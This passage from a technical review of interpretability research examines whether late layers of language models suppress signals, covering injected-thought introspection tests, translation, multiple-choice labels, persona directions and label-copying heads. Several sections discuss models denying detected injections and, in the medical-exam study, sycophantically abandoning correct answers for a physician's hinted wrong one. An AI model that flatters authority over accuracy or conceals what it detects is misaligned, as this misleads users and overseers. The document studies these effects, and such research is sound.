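| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 26–53 | 78 | 55% | 88.6% |

The document that helped both Qwen models made Llama much worse, largely because Llama then answered "yes" in 97 per cent of the runs without an injection.

All three models showed a drop in the final layers, and in each the identification signal peaked about two layers before the end. This is some evidence against the idea that the drop is a mechanism for denying introspection. With the plainest prompt, an injection raised Llama's probability of "yes" at the output by 50.5 points, so Llama often reported the injection. If late layers reduce the signal even in a model that goes on to report it, they may serve a more general purpose, such as preparing the state for the next token. It would help to know whether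 the signal falls further when a model answers "no" than when it answers "yes".

### Three explanations that nobody has tested

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three reasons for the drop and say that they tested none of them directly:

1. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities.
2. The model may have learned from its original training text that claims of introspection by an AI are unlikely.
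3. The question may be so unlike anything in the training data that the model falls back on a cautious "no".

These explanations cover where the tendency to answer "no" came from, but not what happens in the last layers. For example, post-training could have produced a head that subtracts from "yes" or an MLP block that adds to "no".

The third explanation fits some of the paper's other results poorly, because they show that an unfamiliar question doesn't always lead to "no". A vaguer prompt asked whether "some concept" seemed "particularly salient", which is just as odd a question to ask a language model. Without any document, an injection raised the probability of "yes" by 36.2 points. When the prompt about injected thoughts included a poetic text about attention, the probability of "yes" was 47 per cent even with no injection.

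The first explanation has some indirect support. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced this kind of injection test on Anthropic's Claude models. Some older Claude models tended not to take part in introspective exercises. Versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better, though some of these also reported many injections that hadn't happened.

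The most direct test would be to compare a model before and after post-training, but post-training may also create the signal. None of the models Lindsey tested before post-training could distinguish an injection from no injection. Macar, Yang and colleagues also concluded in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), discussed in a later section, that detection comes largely from post-training. If the model has no "yes" signal in its middle layers before post-training, the lack of a late drop would not be evidence for or against suppression.

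### The same drop in two other models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found late drops in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Their method differed in that they injected the concept at one layer and kept adding it while the model read the question and wrote its reply. The states they read with the lens therefore contained the injected vector itself.

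They used the lens on trials in which the model coherently denied detecting anything, and divided the probability of "yes" by the probability of "no". In the middle layers, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in runs without an injection, and it fell in the late layers. In an appendix, they describe the ratio as elevated throughout the network and report a much larger range for the same trials, from a million to a trillion times, so the size of the effect is unclear.

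Like the logit difference between the two words, this ratio can't distinguish a fall in "yes" from a rise in "no". A large increase in the ratio also doesn't mean that "yes" was more likely than "no". If the ratio is 1 to 100,000 without an injection, multiplying it by 1,000 gives only 1 to 100.

The choice of trials also makes the fall in the ratio less informative. Lederman and Mahowald selected trials that ended in a denial, so the ratio will tend to be low at the output, and any trial with a high ratio in the middle layers will show a fall. This selection doesn't explain why the ratio was high in the middle layers. Curves for the trials in which the model reported an injection would show whether the late layers lower the ratio in those trials too.

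Lederman and Mahowald ran the control that was missing from the smaller Qwen experiment. They injected the ten concepts that each model had detected most often and read the layers while the models answered plain questions whose answer was "no". At most layers, the ratio was no higher than without an injection. So in these models, an injection doesn't raise "yes" in the middle layers for every question.

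Questions that more closely resembled the injection test gave less reassuring results. The researchers told Qwen that Donald Trump might be injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, and asked whether he was doing so. At one injection setting, the model said "yes" in 16.3 per cent of its coherent answers, but never without an injection. At the same setting, it claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel that it had hands. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it made either of these claims, but at many other injection layers, it reported an injection in a different model about as often as in itself. The lens control covered only the plain questions, so part of the "yes" reading in the middle layers could be a readiness to agree with any strange claim put in this format.

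Lederman and Mahowald also dispute what Pearson-Vogel and colleagues can establish from their second curve, the one for identifying the injected concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's own experiments, models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect something unusual without identifying it. A correct choice from a list may show only that the effects of an injection persist.

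For example, injecting "programming" into the first message leaves traces of the concept in the stored keys and values. When the word "programming" later appears in a list, attention heads could match it to those traces and raise the score of the corresponding digit, without the model detecting any interference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out. Their data somewhat support this explanation, since the mutual information was highest with prompts where the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance.

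If the middle layers hold only a leftover trace of "programming", then the late layers that clear it away, producing the drop in the second curve, are removing irrelevant information. Calling this suppression of an introspective report would assume that such a report existed.

The "yes" signal might also be less specific to activation changes than it looks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), as summarised by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, found that models that pass the detection test can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to their input text. Nobody has checked whether the "yes" reading in the middle layers distinguishes the two.

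### A thought that fades before the output

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the concept came from an instruction instead of an injected vector. Lindsey asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and in a second condition told them not to think about the word. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between the model's states and a concept vector for the word, averaged over the sentence's tokens. This measures a concept direction rather than a word prediction, but the resulting curve across layers also reverses.

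All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most represented it above the baseline for unrelated words. The gap between the two conditions usually appeared in the second half of the network and narrowed towards the end. In the final layer, the word's representation was still above the baseline in the Claude 3 models but had fallen back to it in newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey suggests that the older models treated the instruction partly as an impulse to say the word, and that the newer ones could represent it silently.

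Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Prompts that only mentioned the word, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", produced much smaller gaps or none, so the word's presence in the prompt can't explain the effect.

The late fall can occur without an opposing component. The model writes the same sentence in both conditions, so its final states must lead to nearly the same next-token predictions. The two sets of states can still differ in directions that hardly affect the prediction, as they apparently did in the Claude 3 models, but they should differ little in the directions that would make the model write "aquariums".

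Cosine similarity compares the concept with the whole state, so it also falls if later layers write large vectors in other directions. The last layers of Opus 4.1 may be filling the state with information about the next word. The difference between older and newer models would then reflect how much their last layers write. Lindsey warns that differences between the Claude models are hard to attribute to any one cause, because the models differ in many other ways.

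### English words on the way to Chinese

In two studies from 2024, the task provides a fairly natural explanation for why the word's score falls. Both studies used old models, so the layer numbers are of historical interest, but the patterns show what a reversal can look like when there is no obvious reason for suppression.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. One prompt listed French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur", so the model had to supply the Chinese word for "flower". The researchers chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English equivalents, so they could track both with the logit lens.

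Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the network. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it, and jumped in the last five layers. In the 80-layer model, English dominated in layers 41 to 70 and Chinese from layer 71 onwards. The pattern was the same in all three sizes of Llama-2, and the researchers found early evidence of it in Mistral-7B.

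This could mean that the model first finds the English word and then translates it. Wendler and colleagues suggest instead that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower in a form that isn't tied to any language, but that lies closer to the English word because the training text was mostly English. The lens would then show "flower" because it is the closest word to the concept, and the word's score would fall as the model turned the concept into Chinese. By the researchers' measure, only about 20 per cent of the model's state lay in directions that strongly affect the unembedding matrix's output until layer 70, after which the share rose to 30 per cent. Most of the state in the middle layers therefore had little effect on the lens's predictions.

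The researchers avoided the tuned lens because it would have hidden the effect they were looking for. They didn't intervene on the English direction, so they couldn't establish whether the model needs it to predict the Chinese word.

The strength of the detour also depended on the vocabulary. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese token rose alongside the English one. English still came first with German, French and Russian words, many of which Llama-2 splits into several tokens. A reversal can therefore depend partly on how a tokeniser splits a language's words.

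A switch from a Chinese "yes" in the middle layers to an English one in the last layers would not explain the drop in Qwen, a Chinese company's model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added the probability of the Chinese equivalent to that of the English spellings, as Lederman and Mahowald did in the larger Qwen, so such a switch would have left the total unchanged in both models.

The general pattern also appears outside translation and in newer models. In Claude, the Jacobian lens's readings shift in the late layers from unspoken concepts to the next token.

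### Familiar letters before the right ones

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied how models answer multiple-choice questions. In the simplest task, the prompt contained the statement that corn is yellow, a question about the colour of corn, and a list of four colours. The model only had to give the letter beside "yellow".

With the usual letters A to D, the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct settled on an answer at layer 24. The researchers established this by activation patching, in which they replaced the last token's state with the state from a run where a different letter was correct. Doing this at layer 24 switched the model's answer, and the later layers didn't switch it back. Those layers mainly raised the score of the chosen letter and slightly lowered the scores of the others.

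The researchers then labelled the choices Q, Z, R and X, including in the prompt's worked examples. In Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the middle layers sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D before the late layers switched to the letters in the prompt. The models still reached the correct answer.

The most likely explanation is that multiple-choice questions in training text nearly always use A to D. A late layer might produce the switch by lowering the scores of the familiar letters, or only by raising the scores of the unfamiliar ones. The published patching results for layer 24 don't settle which, because they concern how the model selects an answer, not how it replaces one set of letters with another.

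Wiegreffe and colleagues plotted logits as well as probabilities, partly because a plot of probabilities may not show that a component has pushed a letter's score below the vocabulary average. In that plot, both values are close to zero.

### Where a signal is readable, and why it falls

Layer readings can show where a signal becomes readable if the runs being compared differ only in the supposed cause. The Qwen experiment meets this condition because its transcripts are identical. By about layer 48, the state at the last token contained information about an injection that had ended before the question began, and the lens could decode that information as a "yes".

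These readings can't show why the signal fell, because the curve for "yes" could look the same whether late components subtracted from "yes" or added to "no".

The order in which the answers appear hints at whether late layers oppose earlier ones. In the multiple-choice study, letters specific to the prompt replaced the default letters, whereas in Qwen the model's usual "no" replaced the "yes" caused by the injection. A model refining a rough first guess would more naturally move from the default to the specific answer, so the Qwen drop is a better candidate for real opposition than the English words or the default letters. But the late layers could equally be discarding a weak signal the model doesn't use. To tell which, researchers would have to change what the late layers write and measure "yes" at the output, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge they didn't do.

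## Evidence from concept and trait directions

The logit lens can track "yes" through a network because "yes" is a token. No single token stands for sycophancy or a sense of humour, so researchers who study traits track a concept direction instead. How they compute that direction, and whether they recompute it at every layer, can create or hide a reversal in the concept's score.

### How researchers compute a trait score

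Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a tool that predicts how a chatbot will behave from the instructions its designer has written. It computes trait scores in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in four steps:

1. **Contrasting prompts.** For each trait, the researchers generated five pairs of opposing instructions. For empathy, one instruction asked for deep understanding and its opposite asked for detachment.
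2. **Responses.** The model answered 40 questions under each of the ten instructions. A second model rated how strongly each of the 400 responses expressed the trait, and the researchers dropped those that didn't match their instruction.
3. **Difference of means.** At each layer, they averaged the model's states over the tokens of each response, then over all the responses in each group. The direction b is the positive group's average minus the negative group's.
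4. **Projection.** The score of a new state a is

trait score = (a · b) / ‖b‖

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. In the tool, a is the state at the last token of the designer's instructions, so the score is available before the chatbot has written anything.

The natural dividing line between positive and negative responses is the midpoint of their average scores, and a score of zero has no special meaning. If the positive responses average 12 along the direction and the negative ones average 8, the midpoint is 10, so a new state that scores 9 is closer to the negative group even though its score is well above zero.

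Scores for different traits aren't comparable either. Karny and colleagues found that the raw scales varied widely between traits, so they divided each score by the most extreme score they could produce for that trait with instructions written for the purpose. Shorter instructions also gave larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning. The researchers suggest that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but their formula uses only the last token, so the cause is unclear. Comparisons between two sets of prompts are therefore more reliable when the prompts are the same length.

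The contrasting prompts may also fail to produce contrasting responses. If the model refuses to act out cruelty and no one checks its responses, a direction labelled "cruelty" might partly measure refusal. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, computed directions for 385 traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they named only the trait to act out, the model gave too few usable responses for the harmful side of 18 of 54 morally loaded traits. It gave enough for all 54 when they also asked it to play a fictional character known for the trait.

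### Three curves for the same trait

Researchers can plot a trait across layers in three ways. They can fit a direction at one layer and project every layer's state onto it, fit a new direction at each layer, or train a probe at each layer and plot its accuracy.

These curves can disagree even when all three are correct. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and the model represents a trait in the first number up to layer 40 and in the second by layer 60:

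| | Layer 20 | Layer 40 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between trait text and neutral text | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 6) |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gap along the direction fitted at layer 20 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Gap along a direction fitted at each layer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Probe accuracy | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The accuracies assume that the scores in each group follow a bell curve and that the probe's threshold is halfway between the groups. The trait score rises and then vanishes along the fixed direction, but keeps growing when the direction is refitted. The probe's accuracy stays the same because the spread within each group grows as fast as the gap between the groups.

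Of the three, only the fixed direction lets researchers split the score into direct contributions, because it measures every component's output against the same vector. But re-encoding and suppression look the same on this curve, and the fall to zero in the example is re-encoding. Refitting avoids that problem but can hide real opposition between components. If one component removes the trait along the old direction while another writes it along a new one, the refitted curve may not fall.

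Another weakness of probe accuracy is that it can't exceed 100 per cent, so it can stay nearly flat while the trait score falls by a large amount. For example, if the gap between the groups halves from 12 standard deviations to 6, accuracy stays above 99 per cent.

In real models, the direction for a trait turns between layers. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction at each layer for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, and measured how similar each trait's directions were across layers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply after the attention block of layer 20, and then stayed much the same until the end. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the sharp turn came at layer 14.

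A researcher who fitted a direction at layer 10 of this Qwen model might see the score drop at layer 20 and conclude that the attention block suppressed the trait. A direction fitted at layer 22 would make the trait seem to appear suddenly at layer 20. A direction fitted after the turn is a reasonable choice for studying a drop in the last few layers, but researchers have to locate the turn separately in each model. In a preliminary analysis of Gemma 3 12B, Izawa and colleagues found several sharp turns.

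### Putting the layers on one scale

Even when the direction stays the same, raw projections at different layers aren't directly comparable, partly because the residual stream's norm grows with depth. Suppose neutral text averages 5 on a trait direction at layer 20, with a standard deviation of 1, and a sycophantic reply scores 8. At layer 60, neutral text averages 40, with a standard deviation of 10, and the reply scores 50. The reply's raw score has risen from 8 to 50, but it has dropped from three standard deviations above the neutral average to one.

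The following procedure gives a curve that can be compared across layers:

1. Choose neutral text that matches the test prompts in format, length and the position of the token being read.
2. At each layer, record the mean and standard deviation of the neutral text's scores.
3. Subtract that mean from each test score and divide by that standard deviation.
4. Do the same for many random directions.
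5. Shuffle the labels of the contrasting responses, compute the direction again, and repeat this many times.

Researchers should also report the means and standard deviations, because a standardised score can fall even when nothing has subtracted from the trait. In the example, the reply's lead over neutral text grew from 3 to 10 while its standardised score dropped from 3 to 1. The trait became harder to pick out because other information varied more along the same direction.

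Random directions are a weaker baseline than directions computed from shuffled labels. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector will usually miss the few directions along which the model's states vary most. Directions from shuffled labels come from real states, so they are more likely to pick up outliers and other features unrelated to the trait. If the researchers chose the layer or prompts after looking at the results, they should repeat that choice for every shuffle. A reversal in the trait's curve is interesting only if it is larger than the reversals that shuffled labels usually produce.

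A probe trained on shuffled labels should have chance accuracy on new examples. A control task is a stricter check. It gives each word a random label that stays the same throughout the data, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. If the probe is about as accurate on the control task as on the real property, the real result may also be due to memorisation.

At layer 20, Geng and colleagues computed up to five directions for each trait, each from the responses of a different pair of fictional characters. Two directions for the same trait had a median similarity of 0.595 (1 would mean identical), while directions for randomly chosen pairs of different traits had a median of 0.003. The directions therefore contain information about particular traits, but directions for the same trait were far from identical even within one layer. If directions from two layers had a similarity of 0.6,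 and each came from as few responses as these did, the difference could be sampling noise rather than a real change in direction between layers.

They also tested what the directions measure by applying them to quotations from 256 fictional characters not used to build them. The median correlation between a character's trait scores and human ratings of that character was 0.328. The correlation was zero or negative for about 5 per cent of the characters. Among the best-matched traits, the failures were characters whose way of speaking didn't fit their personality. For example, Aladdin's clever talk scored as studious. A trait score may therefore fall because the model is about to produce a differently worded sentence, even if its representation of the character hasn't changed.

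### What the persona studies tested

Most of these studies compare layers to find the best one to use. Karny and colleagues generated instructions that expressed each trait at five levels of intensity and checked how well the score at each layer predicted the level. At layer 20, which did best on average, the intended level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variance in the scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34 per cent for hallucination. Scores at later layers predicted the level less well on average, but this doesn't mean the traits were weaker there.

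Geng and colleagues chose layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a different reason. They measured how similar the model's trait directions were to one another and compared this with which traits tend to go together in human ratings of fictional characters. The correlation peaked at 0.765 at layer 20, and none of 10,000 random reorderings of the traits produced a correlation close to that. Because the correlation reflects relationships among hundreds of traits, its decline after layer 20 doesn't show that any one trait was suppressed.

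Chen and colleagues (2025) named these trait directions "persona vectors". According to Izawa and colleagues, Chen and colleagues added the vectors at every fourth layer and chose the layer where this changed the model's behaviour most. For most traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this was also layer 20, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was layer 16. A vector added at a late layer has fewer layers left to act on, so its effect can be smaller even if the model represents the trait just as strongly there.

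Izawa and colleagues come closest to studying opposition. Besides computing directions in the residual stream, they computed how each attention and MLP block's output differed between trait and neutral responses. In the earlier layers, the directions for neighbouring attention and MLP blocks were opposed. After the sharp turn at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, the blocks' directions were mostly at right angles to one another.

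This means that in the earlier layers, an MLP block tends to write against the neighbouring attention block's trait-related output. But cosine similarity ignores size. If attention adds 5 along a direction and the MLP subtracts 1, their outputs are exactly opposed, but the stream still gains 4. The MLP could also be removing the attention block's output after using it, as the heads in GELU-4L did with an earlier head's output. The trait's direction in the stream also changes in later layers, so two blocks that oppose each other at layer 8 may do so along a direction that has little to do with the trait at the output.

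The opposition between neighbouring blocks also occurs at the wrong depth to explain a late reversal. If late components suppressed traits, we would expect some of them to write against the trait's direction near the end of the network, but the opposition had mostly disappeared by then. Right angles between blocks don't rule out late suppression, since a block could oppose the trait accumulated in the stream without opposing its neighbours. A direct test would compare each late block's output, including its size, with the stream's own trait direction.

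The study's interventions mainly identified components that support a trait. Adding trait vectors to the output of one block at a time had a large effect only at the attention blocks where the turns occurred. Within those blocks, three heads in each model contributed most to all six traits. The researchers also instructed Qwen to express a trait and removed the heads that contributed most, starting with the three in layer 20. The trait became much weaker in the responses, as judged by another model. Removing random heads caused no such drop.

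Izawa and colleagues also found heads whose output opposed their attention block's overall trait direction, and suggested that these might keep the text coherent by limiting shifts in style. To test these heads, they added trait vectors to them as well as to the supporting heads. For humour in Qwen, the average trait rating they could reach while keeping the text coherent was 41.1 out of 100, compared with 60.7 when they used only the supporting heads. We would expect this if the vectors for the opposing heads point away from humour, and it doesn't show what those heads do in normal use. Removing the opposing heads and checking whether the responses became funnier would test whether they suppress humour.

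### Retained information and misleading signs

A probe can detect a concept at a layer that did nothing to produce it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) computed directions for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probes could recognise toxic text from the early layers onwards, but the average toxicity score rose most steeply at layer 22. The researchers point out that high probe accuracy may only mean that the residual stream has kept information from much earlier layers. A probe at the output may therefore still detect an insult after a late layer has suppressed the model's reaction to it.

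Palit and colleagues therefore look for the layer where the score rises fastest, which they treat as the point where the model forms the concept. But in Llama-3.2-1B, this measure selected layer 1 for truthfulness, where the probe was right only 55.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Refitting the direction at every layer can also make the score jump without any change in how well the model represents the concept.

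To trace what produced the scores, the researchers replaced the MLP blocks with a transcoder, a network whose features are easier to interpret than neurons. They then removed the features that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the prediction of the next token. The average score fell by 60 per cent, from 102.5 to 41.3, and the most likely next token never changed. However, the researchers had selected features that mattered little for that token, and its probability could have changed unnoticed.

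The results for reasoning show why the sign of a score can mislead. At layer 15, the probe correctly classified 87.6 per cent of held-out questions as requiring either a single fact or a combination of several. Yet the score was negative on every prompt in the removal experiment, averaging −21.44. Palit and colleagues conclude that the direction was detecting an absence of reasoning on these prompts.

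The scores could also be negative because zero is badly placed on the scale. The probe's threshold was the midpoint between the two groups' averages, not zero. If questions that need several facts averaged −20 and the others averaged −40, the threshold would be −30, and the probe would classify a score of −21 as reasoning. Standardising the scores against neutral text would show whether the prompts really scored low.

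The sign also affects how we interpret removing a component. When the researchers removed the features specific to the reasoning score, the score rose from −21.44 to −16.39. The usual interpretation is that these features oppose reasoning, but they could also lower the score by the same amount on neutral text and only contribute to the low baseline. Researchers should therefore run the same removal on neutral text and subtract the effect.

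The study also reports that the reasoning score, measured relative to its value at layer 0, fell below zero from layer 6 to layer 14 and recovered at layer 15. The researchers call this "transient suppression" and suggest that combining facts temporarily pushes the model's state towards simple recall. They didn't test this by intervening on the layers where the score fell. The direction was different at each layer, so subtracting the layer-0 value doesn't put the later values on one scale. We would also need the matching curve for simple recall questions, because if it dipped by the same amount, the dip wouldn't be specific to reasoning.

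The "reasoning" direction, too, may measure more than reasoning. One feature that contributed to the score responded to phrases offering two alternatives, such as "formal or casual". It appeared for 71 prompts that required several facts and for none that required simple recall. Part of the dip could therefore reflect how the model processes the wording of a question.

### Was the correct answer erased?

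Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, claim that a model can lose a correct answer altogether. They gave three models multiple-choice medical exam questions, each followed by a hint that someone with a given level of training favoured a particular wrong answer. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly without a hint fell to 15 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 29 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 34 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student had much less effect.

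In Gemma, the logit lens showed the correct letter's probability falling sharply at about layer 28 while the hinted letter's rose sharply. Because probabilities sum to one, the rise could account for some or all of the fall. Joswin and colleagues therefore trained probes to identify the correct letter from the model's state at the last token. They used only prompts without hints for training, then tested the probes on prompts with hints.

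The probes' accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent on questions where the hint changed Gemma's answer, but stayed nearly perfect where the answer didn't change. A linear probe and a more flexible non-linear one gave the same result. Because both probes failed, Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erased the correct answer rather than re-encoding it.

With four options, a probe that found no information would be right about 25 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 5 per cent is well below that, so this probe must have been consistently detecting something else. The researchers say that the state now encodes the hinted answer in the part that the probe reads.

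This result might have little to do with erasure, because the probe could have been reading the model's choice rather than the correct answer. Without a hint, the model answered all of these questions correctly, so the two were the same letter, and a probe that read only the choice could score above 90 per cent. When the hint changes the model's choice, such a probe will be wrong on nearly every question, and when the model keeps its original answer, the probe will stay right. Joswin and colleagues found this pattern, which would occur whether or not the correct answer was still represented elsewhere in the state.

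The non-linear probe doesn't settle the question, because it too was trained only on prompts without hints. If a hint causes the model to store the correct answer in a new direction, neither probe had examples to learn that direction from. The below-chance accuracy also doesn't show that the model still encodes the correct answer. With two options, a probe that is wrong 95 per cent of the time is as informative as one that is right that often. With four options and the same error rate, ruling out the probe's choice leaves three, and guessing among them would be right about 32 per cent of the time.

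The researchers also describe a case in which Gemma was asked to reason step by step about a patient with diabetes. It worked out the correct test results both with and without a hint from a physician, but with the hint it then chose an option that contradicted those results. This suggests that the hint can change which option the model chooses without removing the medical knowledge needed to choose the right one. However, this is a single example that the researchers selected, and the model could have worked the results out again from the question.

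In another experiment, at the layer where the hinted letter took the lead, they subtracted each question's state without the hint from its state with the hint, then added the difference to the state without the hint. Depending on the model, 63 to 82 per cent of the answers switched to the hinted letter. Adding the full difference recreates the hinted state exactly, so this is activation patching at the last token. The result shows that by this layer the last token's state is enough to change most of the answers, but not whether the change comes from removing the correct letter or from adding the hinted one.

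The average of these differences over all questions had almost no effect. Joswin and colleagues infer that the influence of authority depends on the content of each question. But the hinted letter varied between questions, so a push towards B on one question could cancel a push towards C on another. Averaging separately for each combination of correct and hinted letters would show whether the content of the question matters.

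To test for re-encoding, researchers would need to train a new probe on prompts with hints and check it on questions left out of its training. The hinted letter was always wrong, so a probe that detected only the hint could rule out one option and be right a third of the time. Accuracy well above 33 per cent on the questions where the model changed its answer would mean the correct letter was still in the state. If accuracy stayed at 33 per cent, erasure would be more plausible, but only at the last token, since the model might still hold the answer at earlier tokens.

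## Evidence from removing or replacing components

Joswin and colleagues used probes to argue that a physician's hint had erased a correct answer from a model's state, but a probe can't identify the component that changed the model's choice. In an older study of a similar failure, in which false examples in the prompt lead a model to the wrong answer, researchers removed the attention heads that seemed responsible.

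### False examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, asked 11 models to classify texts from 14 datasets, which covered sentiment, hate speech, paraphrases, logical inference and topics. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new text for the model to label. The examples had correct labels in one version of the prompt and permuted labels in the other, so that in a sentiment task every positive text was labelled "negative" and every negative text "positive". The models are all old now, so the method matters more than the layer numbers.

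In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower after 40 permuted examples than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples had taught it.

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to measure accuracy at every layer. In the early layers, the two kinds of prompt gave similar accuracy. In GPT-J, their accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with permuted ones. The logit lens prediction at layer 16 was more accurate than the model's output on all but one dataset, and in Llama-2-7B the prediction at layer 19 was more accurate than the output on all 14.

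This curve tracks accuracy over many prompts instead of the score of one word, but it implies that on some prompts the lens's prediction was correct in the middle layers and wrong later. A constant bias in the lens is an unlikely cause. On tasks with two labels, a prediction counted as correct if the right label's probability was above its own median for the dataset. A lens that gave "positive" too high a probability on every text would also raise that median, so the bias would not affect the measured accuracy.

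The researchers call the late decline "overthinking", which assumes that the ordinary meaning of the labels gives the right answer. But one could argue that 40 consistent examples redefine the labels, and that the model is right to follow them. To test whether the labels' meaning mattered, the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in one sentiment dataset. Accuracy still declined in the later layers, but stopping at an earlier layer no longer did better than chance. The middle layers therefore seem to rely on what the labels mean, and the later layers on the pattern in the prompt.

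### Late heads and late MLP blocks

Zeroing all the late layers is equivalent to the logit lens, so it adds nothing to the curve. Halawi and colleagues therefore also zeroed only the late attention heads, or only the late MLP blocks, and let everything else run. "Late" means after layer 16 in GPT-J, after layer 30 in GPT-2 XL and after layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. These are the average accuracies over the 14 datasets:

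| Model and examples | Full model | Without late heads | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, permuted | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-J, correct | 65.5% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, permuted | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, correct | 54.2% | 54.1% | 52.5% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, permuted | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| GPT-NeoX, correct | 61.7% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 62.2% |

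In GPT-J, removing the late heads recovered ten points with permuted examples and lost only one with correct examples. Removing the late MLP blocks made almost no difference. The late heads therefore cause most of the decline in this model.

By contrast, no removal changed the accuracy of GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) with permuted examples by more than a point, which is less than the standard errors of about 1.5 points. Even removing all the late layers raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, so there was hardly any decline after layer 32 that the heads could have caused.

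### Five heads that copy labels

Halawi and colleagues suspected that some late heads look for earlier examples of the same class as the new text and copy their labels. They gave each head a score:

score = A(same class) − A(other classes) / (number of labels − 1)

Here A is the share of the head's attention from the new text to the labels of earlier examples. Suppose the labels are "vegetable", "sport" and "animal", the new text is "beet", and every vegetable in the prompt is labelled "sport". A head that puts 60 per cent of its attention on the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and 20 per cent in total on the labels after sports and animals, scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that attends equally to the labels of all three classes scores zero.

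The researchers computed the scores on a toy dataset of this kind and removed the five highest-scoring heads from GPT-J, about 1 per cent of the total. This shrank the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with permuted ones by an average of 38.9 per cent across the 14 other datasets, and accuracy with correct examples fell only slightly. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap, and sometimes widened it. The researchers used the toy dataset to choose the heads, so they can't have selected them for their effect on the other 14.

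The 38.9 per cent reduction is close to the most that late attention can account for. Removing all the late heads narrows GPT-J's gap from 28.1 to 16.9 points, or by 40 per cent, and removing all the late layers leaves 16.3 points. More than half of the gap therefore exists by layer 16. If the two averages are comparable, the five heads account for nearly all of the gap that develops after that layer.

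It is less clear whether the five heads lower the score of the correct label or only raise that of the wrong (permuted) one. Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's own output and found that the five heads raised the permuted label by an average of 6.5 more than the correct one. For random sets of five heads, the average was −0.04. But this difference could come entirely from a rise in the permuted label. They also normalised each head's output separately, so 6.5 isn't the amount that a head contributes to the model's logits.

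Removing the five heads helps the correct label against the wrong one, so they pass the removal test for competing circuits. The heads appear to work by copying, so they probably compete by promoting the wrong label rather than suppressing the correct one. Comparing the correct label with a third label, on tasks with at least three, would help to settle this.

The researchers acknowledge that zeroing the heads may also have pushed the model into unusual states. The control with random heads partly addresses this problem, but the chosen heads might have had larger average outputs than the random ones. Replacing each head's output with its average would be a fairer test.

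### The same decline in other models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the layer readings with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two sizes of GPT-Neo, three models on which the logit lens works badly. On a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy with false examples peaked at about 40 to 45 per cent in an early layer and fell to chance at the output.

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) checked somewhat newer models in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. They found the late decline on all eight of their classification tasks, using Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a LayerSkip version of each. LayerSkip models receive extra training that makes their middle layers better at predicting the output, so a decline in these models is harder to attribute to a lens that misreads those layers.

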